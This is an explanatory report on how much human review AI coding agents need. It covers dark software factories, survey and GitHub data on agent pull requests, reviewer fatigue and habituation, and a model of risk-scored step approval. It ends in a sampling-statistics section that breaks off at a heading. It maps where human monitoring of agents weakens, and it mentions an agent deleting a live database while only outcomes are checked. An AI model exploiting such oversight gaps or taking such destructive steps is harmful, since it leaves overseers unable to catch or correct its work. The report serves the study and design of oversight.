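# Human oversight of autonomous AI development: how much review is adequate

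## What is left for people to do when AI agents do the development?

Human oversight of software development is the checking that people do on a program before and after it goes into use. For decades, people did part of this checking as they wrote the code, because writing it by hand meant looking at it. Coding agents now let people produce software without looking at the code. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. A person can describe a feature in a paragraph and come back later to a finished version with its own tests. A few teams have gone further and run a software factory, also called a dark factory, in which agents write, test and release code that no person reads. There is no settled answer to how much of the agents' work people should examine, or how closely.

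### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after they have paid. With human programmers, a product manager reads the request and decides whether it is worth a week of an engineer's time. A programmer works out the design, including what happens if the parcel has already left, then writes the code, runs it and adds tests. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a request for approval to add the changes to the main code. A server runs the tests. A colleague reads the change, asks questions, perhaps sends it back, and eventually approves it. Someone releases it, often to a few customers at first, and an engineer on call watches the error reports.

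People look at this change at six points: the request, the design, the code as it is written, the finished pull request, the release, and the behavior in use. When companies talk about review, they usually mean only the pull request. The longest of the six is probably the programmer's look at the code as it is written, which nobody logs.

*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same route with agents. Requests from engineers, managers and users go into a queue, along with incidents. An agent takes an item from the queue and builds the change. Tests, security scans and static analysis (programs that inspect code without running it) then run automatically. Next comes the review gate, where the change is accepted or rejected. After release, monitoring tools add any problems they detect to the queue. Osmani writes that nearly every stage costs next to nothing, except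 the review gate, because judgment does not scale the way generation does.

In the shop, a complaint could enter the queue and an agent could design, write and test the address feature before any employee had thought about it. The manager's check of the request may disappear, since it existed partly to save engineers' time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) quotes Harjot Gill, who runs the AI code review company CodeRabbit, as saying that this early check is gone and that review is the only one left. The programmer's check of the design and of each line also disappears, so the reviewer first sees the change when it is complete. Osmani would move some of the review earlier by having a person read a two-hundred-line plan before the agent starts, so that they have less need to work out the same decision from two thousand lines of code afterwards.

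Code review does more than find bugs. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers sorted 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects. The rest taught something, shared context, proposed a better approach or kept up the team's norms. These counts don't measure the value of the comments, since a single one can prevent an outage while fifty others are about variable names. But a team that stops reading code also loses a way of keeping its members informed about their own system, which a better bug-finding tool will not replace.

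### Shapiro's levels and StrongDM's two rules

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for how much of the programming a person has handed over to AI. It is modeled on the levels of driving automation and runs from 0 to 5. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) lists the steps.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggestions or pasted snippets |
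| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Leaves most of the writing to the AI and reviews code full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, like a manager |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and reads no code |

At level 3, the person's whole job is reading code. At level 4, reading code is no longer the job, and at level 5 nobody does it. Shapiro describes level 5 as "a black box that turns specs into software." A spec, or specification, states what the software must do and is written before or apart from the code. The scale ranks how much work is delegated, but it is a poor guide to how well that work is checked. A level 3 developer who skims may catch fewer errors than a level 5 team with excellent tests. Phoenix's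 *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* treats the level as a property of the code repository, so the same engineer could work at level 5 on one project and level 3 on the next.

The best-known team at level 5 is at StrongDM, a company that sells access management and security software. Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. Under the rules McCarthy (2026) describes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, humans may not write or review the code. They write specifications and scenarios of use, and judge the software by how often it would satisfy a user across those scenarios.

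In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the three-person team in October 2025, when it already had working demonstrations. The team spent its time on the system around the agents, looking for ways to make the agents prove that the software worked. Willison was impressed but remarked that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code. Neither account gives the number of faults that reached customers.

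Dex Horthy, a co-founder of the company HumanLayer, also ran an automated factory in which no person looked at the code, but Osmani reports that it ended after about four months in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to diagnose. With only one team on each side, these cases show that a small group of experienced engineers can build working software this way and that a group that knows the tools well can still fail.

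### How far the delegation has spread

Agents have quickly taken over much of the work of writing code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026), respondents estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code entirely, on average, and around 22% of respondents put the share above 80%.

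Those figures cover who writes the code. The most recent figures on who reads it come from a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by LeadDev, a publisher for that profession, and sponsored by Gill's company. Kerner reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the main codebase. Much of this review evidently falls short of reading the code, since 58% of respondents said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

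Teams that read no code at all are rare. Shapiro knew of a handful in January, each with fewer than five people. *Dark Factory*, a page by Tessl, which sells tools for agents, still describes the practice as real for a handful of tiny teams and contested as a general model. Some firms fall between these teams and the majority, and decide change by change whether a human needs to review the code. Gill's own company releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. If an engineer keeps shipping risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer until the engineer's record improves.

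Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined public records of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found no recorded review on 61% of them. A missing record does not prove that nobody looked. In projects where they could compare agents with people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had none, against 35% of the human ones. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed only accepted pull requests. They found that the share of agents' work accepted without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human work.

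So reviewing may have recovered. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who started the agent; the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author approving their own work.

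### Approving steps, supervising, and judging the result

"A human in the loop" can mean several different jobs. One is step-by-step approval, in which the agent proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and waits for a person to agree before taking it. This was still common in spring 2026. Of the 1,100 people who answered the survey in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

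Unlike an approver, a supervisor lets the agent carry on unless they decide to stop it. The work therefore continues unwatched when the supervisor is away, rather than halting as it would without an approver. Supervision is attractive because one person can oversee several agents at once, but that person has to notice trouble without being prompted to look.

Outcome validation means judging software by how it behaves, without reading its code. The shop's manager would try changing an address before dispatch, after dispatch and to another country, then accept or reject the feature based on what happened. The manager has no say in the steps the agent takes, so outcome validation can't prevent it from deleting the live customer database along the way. Step approval could prevent the deletion, but it is much less effective against a bad overall design in which every step looks reasonable. Reading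 a pull request falls between supervision and outcome validation, since the agent has finished but the reader can still see how the code works.

Osmani divides the work similarly. Agents investigate a bug, write the fix and run the tests. The person decides whether the approach was right, whether the evidence holds up, and whether to approve the fix. The person also bears the consequences of being wrong.

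### Counting what gets through

Four terms help compare these arrangements. The defect rate, *q*, is the share of changes that contain a significant fault before any review. The review share, *f*, is the share of changes that a person examines. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a reviewer who examines a defective change finds the defect. An escaped defect is one that passes every check and ends up in use.

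If a person examines a share *f* of the changes, and finds a share *d* of the defective ones among them, then that person finds *f* × *d* of all the defective changes. Assume that someone repairs every defect found and that no other check stands in the way. The rest escape:

escaped share = *q*(1 − *f* × *d*)

Take 1,000 changes of which 50 are defective, so that *q* is 0.05. The numbers are made up for the arithmetic.

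| Policy | Found | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Read a fifth, *d* = 0.8 | 8 | 42 |
| Read everything, *d* = 0.6 | 30 | 20 |

The careful reviewer, who reads only a fifth of the changes, is much better at spotting defects than the hurried one who reads them all, but still lets through more than twice as many. Even a reviewer who caught every defect in that fifth would miss the 40 in the rest. To match the hurried reviewer, the careful one would have to review 750 changes at the same quality. Whether anyone can sustain a detection rate of 0.8 over 750 changes is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

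The calculation also assumes that the fifth of changes the reviewer reads is chosen at random. If someone could choose that fifth so that it contained half of the defective changes, the careful reviewer would find 20 of those 25, and 30 would escape instead of 42. The defect rate, *q*, matters as much as anything the reviewer does. Agents that made only 20 defective changes in 1,000 would do as well with no review as the 50-defect agents do with every change reviewed. The case for the software factory rests on this arithmetic, which depends on somebody knowing *q*.

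Most organizations don't track escaped defects. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said theirs do, fewer than the 30% who said theirs track how much AI they consume. Outsiders can sometimes see signs of these defects in reverts, where a project undoes a change it had accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that projects reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex agent, about half the human rate. This is mildly encouraging about one agent, but it doesn't measure how many defects escaped, because teams also revert sound changes they no longer want and repair many defects without reverting anything.

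More defects also get through review as the volume of changes grows. Half of the LeadDev respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since their teams adopted AI tools. If defect and detection rates stay constant, an increase from 1,000 to 1,250 changes raises the number of defects missed under full reading from 20 to 25.

### What "adequate" can mean

Even if the shop knew all these numbers, it would still have to decide how many escaped defects are too many. There are at least four ways to set that standard.

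People could set a tolerable rate of escaped defects, say 20 per 1,000 changes. This is easy to state and audit, but a garbled confirmation email counts the same as charging a customer twice.

The standard for adequate review could instead be a tolerable expected cost, calculated by multiplying the chance of each kind of failure by the harm it does and adding the cost of checking. Osmani reasons this way in *The Code Nobody Reads*, where how quickly a team can stop reading depends on the cost of checking work nobody read and the cost of undoing a failure that the checks miss. By this standard, the shop might sensibly leave its page layouts unread. But the calculation requires an estimate of the harm, which for rare disasters is mostly guesswork.

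A team can instead require that the worst case be tolerable. It then rejects any process that could let the most damaging defect through, however unlikely that is. If that defect would expose every customer's account, the process is unacceptable even if the average defect is trivial.

Finally, adequate review can mean that someone is able to answer for the result. Osmani says every change needs a person who owns the decision to ship it, even if that person has not read every line. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that existing legal frameworks assume someone looked at the work, and that at StrongDM nobody did. Practitioners disagree about who is accountable. LeadDev asked about a case in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, and 48% of respondents named the person who requested the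 change, while 14% named the person who approved it.

It is also somewhat unclear what being accountable for code involves. A company can accept liability for code that none of its staff has read, and pay when it fails, but only someone who understands the code, or can come to understand it in time, can explain the failure and repair it.

A process can meet one of these standards and fail another. The shop that reads everything at a detection rate of 0.6 meets its limit of 20 faults per 1,000, but one of those 20 may be the fault that exposes the accounts. A shop with a named owner for every change may still exceed that limit by letting 42 faults through.

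## How does a reviewer's workload affect the errors they catch?

The detection rate, *d*, depends partly on how much a reviewer has to read and how quickly. Companies knew this decades before coding agents existed, and some deliberately kept review slow.

### Reading speeds before agents

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal inspection, in which members of a small team prepared separately and then went through a program together with a trained moderator. The teams covered about 150 lines of code an hour, in meetings of two hours at most. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts Fagan's report that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. The meetings may have added little, because Lawrence Votta found in the 1990s that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, and a later comparison of inspections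 with and without meetings showed no significant difference in the defects found. In the lighter reviews that followed, reviewers still read code alone but had no moderator to limit their pace.

In 2006, the software company SmartBear published the best-known figures on review speed, based on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco over ten months. Reviewers who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. SmartBear recommended reading no more than 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. These figures are rough, and SmartBear sells code review software. It counted the defects reviewers found but didn't know how many the code contained. Simple code is quick to read and tends to have fewer defects, so the same pattern could appear even if reading faster didn't cause reviewers to miss more.

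In a 2015 study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Oleksii Kononenko and colleagues traced bug fixes back to the changes that had caused the bugs. They found that reviewers had missed bugs in 54% of the changes they approved, and that reviewers' workload and experience both correlated with the quality of their reviews. The 54% can't be converted into a detection rate, because that would also require knowing how many faulty changes the reviewers had caught.

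If the old review speeds are even roughly right, current workloads leave little time for careful reading. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At Fagan's pace of 150 lines an hour, that is enough time for 900 to 1,500 lines. At 450 lines an hour, it is enough for 2,700 to 4,500 lines, or about two of the 2,000-line changes that Osmani uses as an example.

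### Long watches and rare targets

Reading more slowly does not help if the reader has stopped paying attention. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, published in 1948, in which volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the volunteer had to press a key. The volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came early, and performance then roughly leveled off. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

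People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked observers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When people hardly ever find anything, they stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

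The table applies the error rates from that experiment to 1,000 images.

| Images with a tool | Share of tools missed | Found per 1,000 images | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Suppose that coding agents improve until 10 changes in 1,000 are defective instead of 100, and that reviewers behave like these observers. Escaped defects would fall from 16 to 3. This roughly fivefold drop is a large improvement, but smaller than the tenfold drop in defects overall. A company that still assumed the 16% miss rate it measured when defects were common would underestimate escaped defects by almost half. Its reviewers would also read the same 1,000 changes to find 7 defects instead of 84.

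Besides being rare, the remaining defects may be harder to recognize. If agents stop making obvious mistakes first as they improve, a larger share of the mistakes reviewers face will be subtle. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they now came across subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 26% said less often.

Much of this may not carry over from laboratory searches to reading code. Wolfe's observers knew what a tool looked like and needed only seconds for an image. A code reviewer may spend an hour on a change, doesn't know in advance what the fault looks like, and has to work out what the program does. The reviewer can also run the code or go back to a line that looked odd. That could matter a good deal, since Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the low-prevalence effect largely vanished in a simpler search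 task when observers could correct a hasty answer.

However, the effect does occur among experts doing skilled work. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues reported mixing 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%. Mammograms are static images, though, and code reviewers often struggle to understand what they are reading rather than to spot something in it. Reviewers will probably look less hard as agents improve, but the laboratory percentages shouldn't be used to predict how many bugs they will miss.

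### Overseeing a coding agent in the laboratory

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Looks Fine to Me*, watching 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

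Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Few of the failures came from not checking at all, since participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but their extra checks were often the wrong ones. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

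In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks. In 40, they tested something specific to the requirements, and 35 of those tests exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, participants still failed to see what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to repair it.

Participants usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference does not prove that a longer look would have caught the others. Participants who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with stopping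 to read and think.

More skilled Python programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants fixed silent defects after the agent had visibly failed. When the defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This could mean that complacency returns remarkably quickly, but the second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers still regard it as only suggestive, which seems right.

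In one respect, the conditions were much easier than real work, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. Participants also saw their results halfway through, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Most working reviewers see long runs of acceptable changes and get no such feedback, because few of their employers track the defects that reviewers miss.

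### Approvals rise with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether this happens outside the laboratory by following people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Their data covered about seven months of 2025 and projects with at least 100 stars. They took all 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more such pull requests, ordered them by experience, from a reviewer's first to the latest, and divided them into ten groups.

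| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, comments fell by 22% and the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Between the earlier and later half, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This gap is smaller, as expected, because the two halves are closer together than the first and last tenth. Approval rates are low throughout because many reviews leave remarks without a verdict. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change.

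Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many acceptable changes start approving new ones by reflex. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and if their code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

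The study used several checks to distinguish reviewer habituation from improvement in the agents. Pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so the later ones were probably not much simpler. Approval was also more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which favors habituation, because an improvement in the agents should affect all reviewers' approvals at once. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so it is difficult to separate the effects of experience and date within one person's reviews.

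Another comparison used pull requests by people in the same projects. Reviewers approved 37.8% of these in January and 29.1% in June, while their approval of agents' pull requests was rising, so they had not become more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if the agents were improving and the people were not. Reviewers who dealt with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by about the same amount. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, though all three agents were updated that year and could have improved together.

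The drop in comments is the best evidence for habituation, but it is weaker than it looks. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56. Part of that correlation is almost automatic, because reviewers have to explain the changes they request but can approve without comment. Careful reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better.

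The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a growing backlog, but the records include only when a pull request opened and when the review arrived, not how long anyone spent reading. To find out whether experienced reviewers catch fewer defects than they used to, someone would have to plant known defects in agents' pull requests and measure how many the reviewers catch.

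Agarwal and colleagues found that people now review a larger share of agents' accepted work, which they describe as opposite to this result. Both can be true, because their finding concerns the review share, *f*, while this one concerns what a reviewer does with a change, which affects *d*. A project could require a human approval on every pull request while reviewers read less and less before approving, and the rise in *f* would then hide a fall in *d*.

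### More code, about the same number of comments

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent examiners question developers about AI-made work. To support this proposal, they measured review in open-source AI development projects from 224 organizations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between the two periods.

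Most pull requests still got a review. About 80% of those with no detected AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same as in 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

Review was much less common for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, compared with about half in 2024. The decline was smaller, to around 40%, in projects that were active throughout. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may be running ordinary automation that updates version numbers and needs little review.

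Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention, but reviewers may instead be spreading the same attention over more code. If they write the same number of comments while the volume of code grows to 2.8 times what it was, comments per line fall to about 35% of the earlier rate, which is close to the figure for AI-assisted work. This calculation is approximate because it combines a median for regular contributors with a rate for all reviewed pull requests. Agents may also write longer code for the same purpose, and automated tools may now make some of the minor remarks that people used to make.

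On either reading, humans comment less on each line than before. The decline is large even in pull requests with no detected AI use, although some of these surely contain AI-written code that the researchers could not identify.

### What reviewers say about it

In a survey Newman and colleagues ran in July and August 2026, 56% of the reviewers who could compare their work before and after AI-assisted programming said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become more difficult, and 22% said it had become easier.

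| Since AI-assisted programming | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |

Fifty-six percent of respondents also said that review left them more mentally drained than before. One of the 24 developers interviewed said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." All the respondents worked for one company, only about 9% of those invited took part, and people unhappy with their workload may have been more likely to answer. The survey also did not count missed defects. But the researchers asked people whether their own reviews had become shallower, which is awkward to admit, so the true share whose reviews did could be higher than reported.

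Reviewers used to read an experienced colleague's code less closely than a newcomer's. One interviewee said this no longer works when nobody can tell how much of the code the colleague has looked at, and that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. This adds to the review load even when the number of pull requests stays the same.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it or send the work back. The researchers call this missing work "reviewability debt." A hundred lines with no explanation can therefore take longer to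 review than three hundred with a good one, and reading rates in lines per hour don't capture this.

At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, using AI for some of the reading has not yet made it easier for reviewers to keep up. 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and 78% of those asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the first to try it.

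### Clearer displays, more confidence

If people miss errors because there is too much to read, a better summary should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested this with an agent that finds information on the web. In a first study of twelve people, participants found the agent's record of its steps and screenshots long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

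After trying three other designs with a second group of twelve people, the researchers built a new display. It listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Each item linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve more people then each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four.

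Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. They recognized wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one.

The check marks may explain this. The researchers wrote them by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so the display showed a green mark if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. A participant who accepted a wrong answer might point out that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

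With twelve participants, the estimated effect of the display on accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study does not show that the display had no effect. The range for the rise in confidence about wrong answers barely excludes zero. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task, which probably made the displays matter less than they would in everyday use. Still, a company that judged its review tools by reviewers' confidence would have chosen the new display for the wrong reason. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same problem with confidence among people working on code.

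### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If a reviewer's attention is limited, sending them more work could make the outcome worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, set out to show how this could happen when a person approves an agent's actions step by step. In Turan's setup, an automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

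The reviewer in the model is a formula:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of actions the reviewer has seen so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each action, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

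Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. Turan had labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or too dangerous to allow. The simulation then counted how many of those 83 got through at each threshold because either the guard or the tired reviewer let them pass.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
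|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, the reviewer does better reviewing some of the actions than all of them. The actions that the guard scores as least risky are mostly safe, and reading each one leaves the reviewer less attention for dangerous ones that come later. But if the risk threshold for sending actions to the reviewer is too high, the guard lets too many dangerous actions through, so the safest threshold is an intermediate one.

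Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, says that the result follows from it, and proposes a study with human reviewers to find the real curve. The assumed fall from 100% to 20% is far steeper than anything in Mackworth's experiment, where volunteers still caught more than 70% of the signals after two hours. A reviewer who tired that gradually would lose much less by seeing everything, so the argument for holding actions back would be weaker. Starting with a perfect reviewer is also a generous assumption, since participants in the coding-agent study missed most of the silent defects within six tasks.

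The result also depends on the guard distinguishing risky actions from safe ones to some degree. If its scores were random, the actions it kept from the reviewer would be just as dangerous as the others, and even a reviewer with a 20% chance of catching each one would be better than nobody. The order of review matters too. A reviewer who could handle the riskiest actions first could leave the safer ones until last, where they wouldn't affect the review of the rest. An agent that stops for permission usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its requests can't wait to be sorted. Pull requests can often wait a few hours, so a team has more freedom to choose what its reviewers read while they are fresh.

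## What can people learn by checking only a sample?

A team that can't read every change properly could pick some at random and read those carefully. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 changes are defective, and a reviewer reads 50 changes chosen at random. Even a perfect reviewer will directly catch only about 5% of the defects, or two or three on average.

The same 50 checks are far more useful for judging the agents' work as a whole. Finding a single defect can prompt the team to search for others like it, rewrite the agents' instructions or hold back the release. For this purpose, the number of changes the reviewer reads matters much more than the share of the total. Fifty random checks give about as good an estimate of the defect rate among 100,000 changes as among 1,000, although they would catch only one in 2,000 of the defects in the larger group.

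### The chance of finding a defect

One check of a randomly chosen change turns up a defect with probability *q* × *d*, the defect rate times the detection rate, and turns up nothing with probability 1 − *q* × *d*. The probability that *n* independent checks all turn up nothing is that second number multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance of at least one finding = 1 − (1 − *q* × *d*)ⁿ

If 5% of changes are defective and the reviewer never misses a defect, checking 45 changes gives a 90% chance of finding at least one defect, and checking 90 gives a 99% chance. A reviewer who misses half of the defects has only a 68% chance after 45 checks and needs about 182 to reach 99%. Halving the detection rate roughly doubles the number of checks needed.

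Animal health agencies have the same problem with rare diseases. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* considers a form of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, that European testing programs found in about 0.65 of every 1,000 tests. In a country where the disease was that common, 1,933 tests would find no cases 30% of the time with perfect detection, and 53% of the time if the program detected half of the cases. Such a country could easily report finding no cases while having as much disease as its neighbors.

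### A clean sample and the rule of three

When *n* checks find nothing, the defect rate may be zero, but a low rate could easily produce the same result. The rule of three gives an upper limit for that rate. It starts from the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. For a perfect reviewer, that is the *q* for which

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*. If the reviewer finds only a share *d* of the defects, *q* × *d* replaces *q*, and the limit on *q* becomes 3/(*n* × *d*).

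If a perfect reviewer checks 300 changes and finds no defects, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of changes are defective. If the reviewer misses half of the defects, that limit rises to 2%. If the reviewer catches only 40% of them, close to the share of silent defects that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the limit is 2.5%. The real limit may be even higher, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

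The limit is an upper bound on the defect rate, not an estimate of it. Three hundred clean checks are compatible with a defect rate of 1%, but also with one of 0.01%. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. If one of the 300 checks finds a defect, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the limit rises from 1% to 1.6%.

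The team also has to decide on the number of checks beforehand. If the true defect rate is 1%, a given set of 300 checks has about a 5% chance of finding no defects. But a team that restarts its count after each defect will eventually get 300 clean checks in a row. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide when people have collected enough conversations with an AI agent, and notes that the rule's 95% level is only approximate when they apply it after every conversation.

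Finding out whether a new agent is better than the old one takes many more checks than putting an upper limit on one agent's defect rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives figures for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. By the same standard formula, a team would need around 700 error-free checks of each agent to have the same chance of detecting a fall in the defect rate from 5% to 2.5%.

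### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

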